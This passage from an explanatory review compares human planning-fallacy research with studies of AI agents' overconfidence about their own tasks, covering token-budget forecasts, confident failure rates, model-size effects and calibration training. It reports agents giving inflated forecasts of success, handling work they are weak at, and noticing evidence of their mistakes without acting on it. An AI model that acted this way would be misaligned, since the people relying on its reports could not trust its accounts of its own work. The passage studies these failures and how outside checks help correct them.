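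Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call the high forecasts the reverse of the planning fallacy. The comparison needs some care, because *Self-regulation of time* distinguishes between predicting how many minutes of work a task needs and predicting when it will be finished. Buehler's students predicted a date. A student could be right that her thesis needs 100 more hours and still finish three weeks late because of a job and a cold. The agents predicted only working time and had nothing else to do. Most of their tasks were also short, and people tend to overestimate short durations too.

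When agents predict effort instead of minutes, they tend to underestimate, as the students did. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) took recorded runs and, at each step, asked the model that had produced the run how much more it would need to finish, usually in tokens. They tested five models in four settings, and in all 20 combinations the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. Both results would make sense if models predict that their work will go smoothly but lack information about how fast their hardware runs.

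In runs that were going to fail, the models still mostly called the task feasible after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run when the model called the task impossible still cut the tokens used in failed runs by 28% to 64%, and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Whether models act on what they know

To judge whether a long plan will succeed, planners have to combine their chances of completing each step. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people overestimate these combined chances and are therefore too optimistic about their plans.

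In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) looked for a similar problem in 16 language models, using about 250,000 test instances. The study measured confidence by how much a model bet on its answer, whether it declined to answer, whether it chose an easy or a hard question, whether it asked a tool or a person for help, and how much it hedged.

For tasks that combined two subjects, Wang defined a "compositional calibration error", which is the average of

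|p₂ − a₂| − |p₁ − a₁|

Here p₂ and a₂ are the model's predicted and actual accuracy on the combined task, and p₁ and a₁ are the same for the main subject alone. Suppose a model predicts 85% on law questions and gets 80%, then predicts 85% on tasks combining law and arithmetic and gets 50%. Its errors are 0.05 and 0.35, so its compositional error is 0.30. In the larger version of the experiment, the models' errors ranged from 0.43 to 0.76. These figures are hard to interpret, because if each combined task is scored as right or wrong, even a sensible forecast of 50% is off by 0.5. The averages are easier to interpret, since they show that every model was more than 73% confident on the combined tasks but none got more than 54% of them right.

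Wang then tested whether models would hand over work in their weak subjects. The "confident failure rate" is the share of this work that a model did by itself and got wrong.

| Condition | Average confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model had no information about its record | 60.0% |
| The model saw its own scores | 60.5% |
| The model saw its scores and an instruction to use them | 51.4% |
| A separate program decided what to hand over | 14.3% |

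Wang concludes that the models' main problem is control, not monitoring. The first two rows support this, since information about their weaknesses didn't change what the models did. Work that the program hands over can't count as a confident failure, however badly it is done, so the result in the last row is less impressive than it looks. With a helper who got half of the handed-over work right, the overall success rate rose from 37% to 48%.

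The models Barkan and colleagues tested acted on their stated chances of success, but MetaLoop and MIRROR found that models often didn't act on their confidence. This may be because Barkan and colleagues had the model state its chances and decide whether to take the job in the same exchange, and told it the exact penalty for failure.

In *MEDLEY-BENCH*, Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026) also separate judgment from action. They gave 130 ambiguous problems to 35 models. Each model answered alone, revised its answer using a checklist, then revised it again after seeing the answers of eight other AI systems. The evaluation score measures how well a model assessed the quality of reasoning, and the control score measures how well it adjusted its approach and resisted unjustified pressure. The researchers conclude that evaluation improves with model size while control does not, using the GPT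 and Gemma families as their main examples, but their published scores don't support this conclusion.

| Model | Evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 |
| Gemma 3N (4B) | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 69.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 72.9 | 80.1 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 62.3 | 69.7 |

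In both families, control and evaluation rise and fall together. The test also provides little evidence about long tasks, because it measures how models revise their opinions, and 100 of the 130 problems have no single right answer.

Records of long runs give more direct evidence of poor control. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, the agents had come across evidence of their mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A language model classified the runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Similarly, in half the runs of Cole and colleagues' engineering tasks, the agent mentioned a risk that its work would not work on new cases, but its forecasts in those runs were as inflated as in the others.

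### People's errors and agents' errors

None of these studies asked people and AI agents to forecast their success on the same long task. Barkan and colleagues say that testing people on their long coding tasks would have cost far too much. Wang ran a pilot with 20 people, whose confident failure rate was zero, compared with 39% for the best model. But the tasks were not long, and the people had few weaknesses to misjudge because they got nearly all the questions right in the first experiment.

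The separate studies suggest that people and agents both expect their work to go better than it does, and that both can overlook evidence that should make them more cautious. Buehler's observers were not optimistic about other people's deadlines, but Kaddour and colleagues found that models were overconfident about other models' solutions as well as their own. A second person may therefore be a better check on a plan than a second language model.

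Experience alone doesn't reliably correct overconfidence in people or models. Fox was overconfident despite having seen many textbook projects overrun, and Barkan and colleagues' models stayed overconfident after repeated failures. Training helps models more. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the outcome of the whole task, which cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making it less successful. The trained agent could tell from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

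Some outside checks help too. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But more checking doesn't help if the checks cover the wrong cases. Cole and colleagues gave finished agents an extra hour on two tasks and told some of them to keep a change only if it improved the score on the example cases. Those agents changed their work less often but did not score higher.

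Base rates can correct an agent's average forecast almost completely. Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT's forecasts statistically to match its actual results, which reduced the calibration error to 0.01. But the adjustment didn't change how the forecasts ranked the solutions, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. A user would know that about a third of the solutions worked, but would have little idea which ones.

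Agents are easier than people to forecast in this way because a developer can run an agent on the same task eight times and on thousands of similar ones, while a student writes only one thesis. METR's time horizon uses a reference class to predict an agent's success from its results on other tasks of the same length. Its weakness, like that of the Edinburgh forecast, is that somebody has to decide which past tasks are similar enough. In Cole and colleagues' study, scores fell by about 11 points when the hidden cases were of the same kind as the examples, and by about 24 when they were deliberately different.
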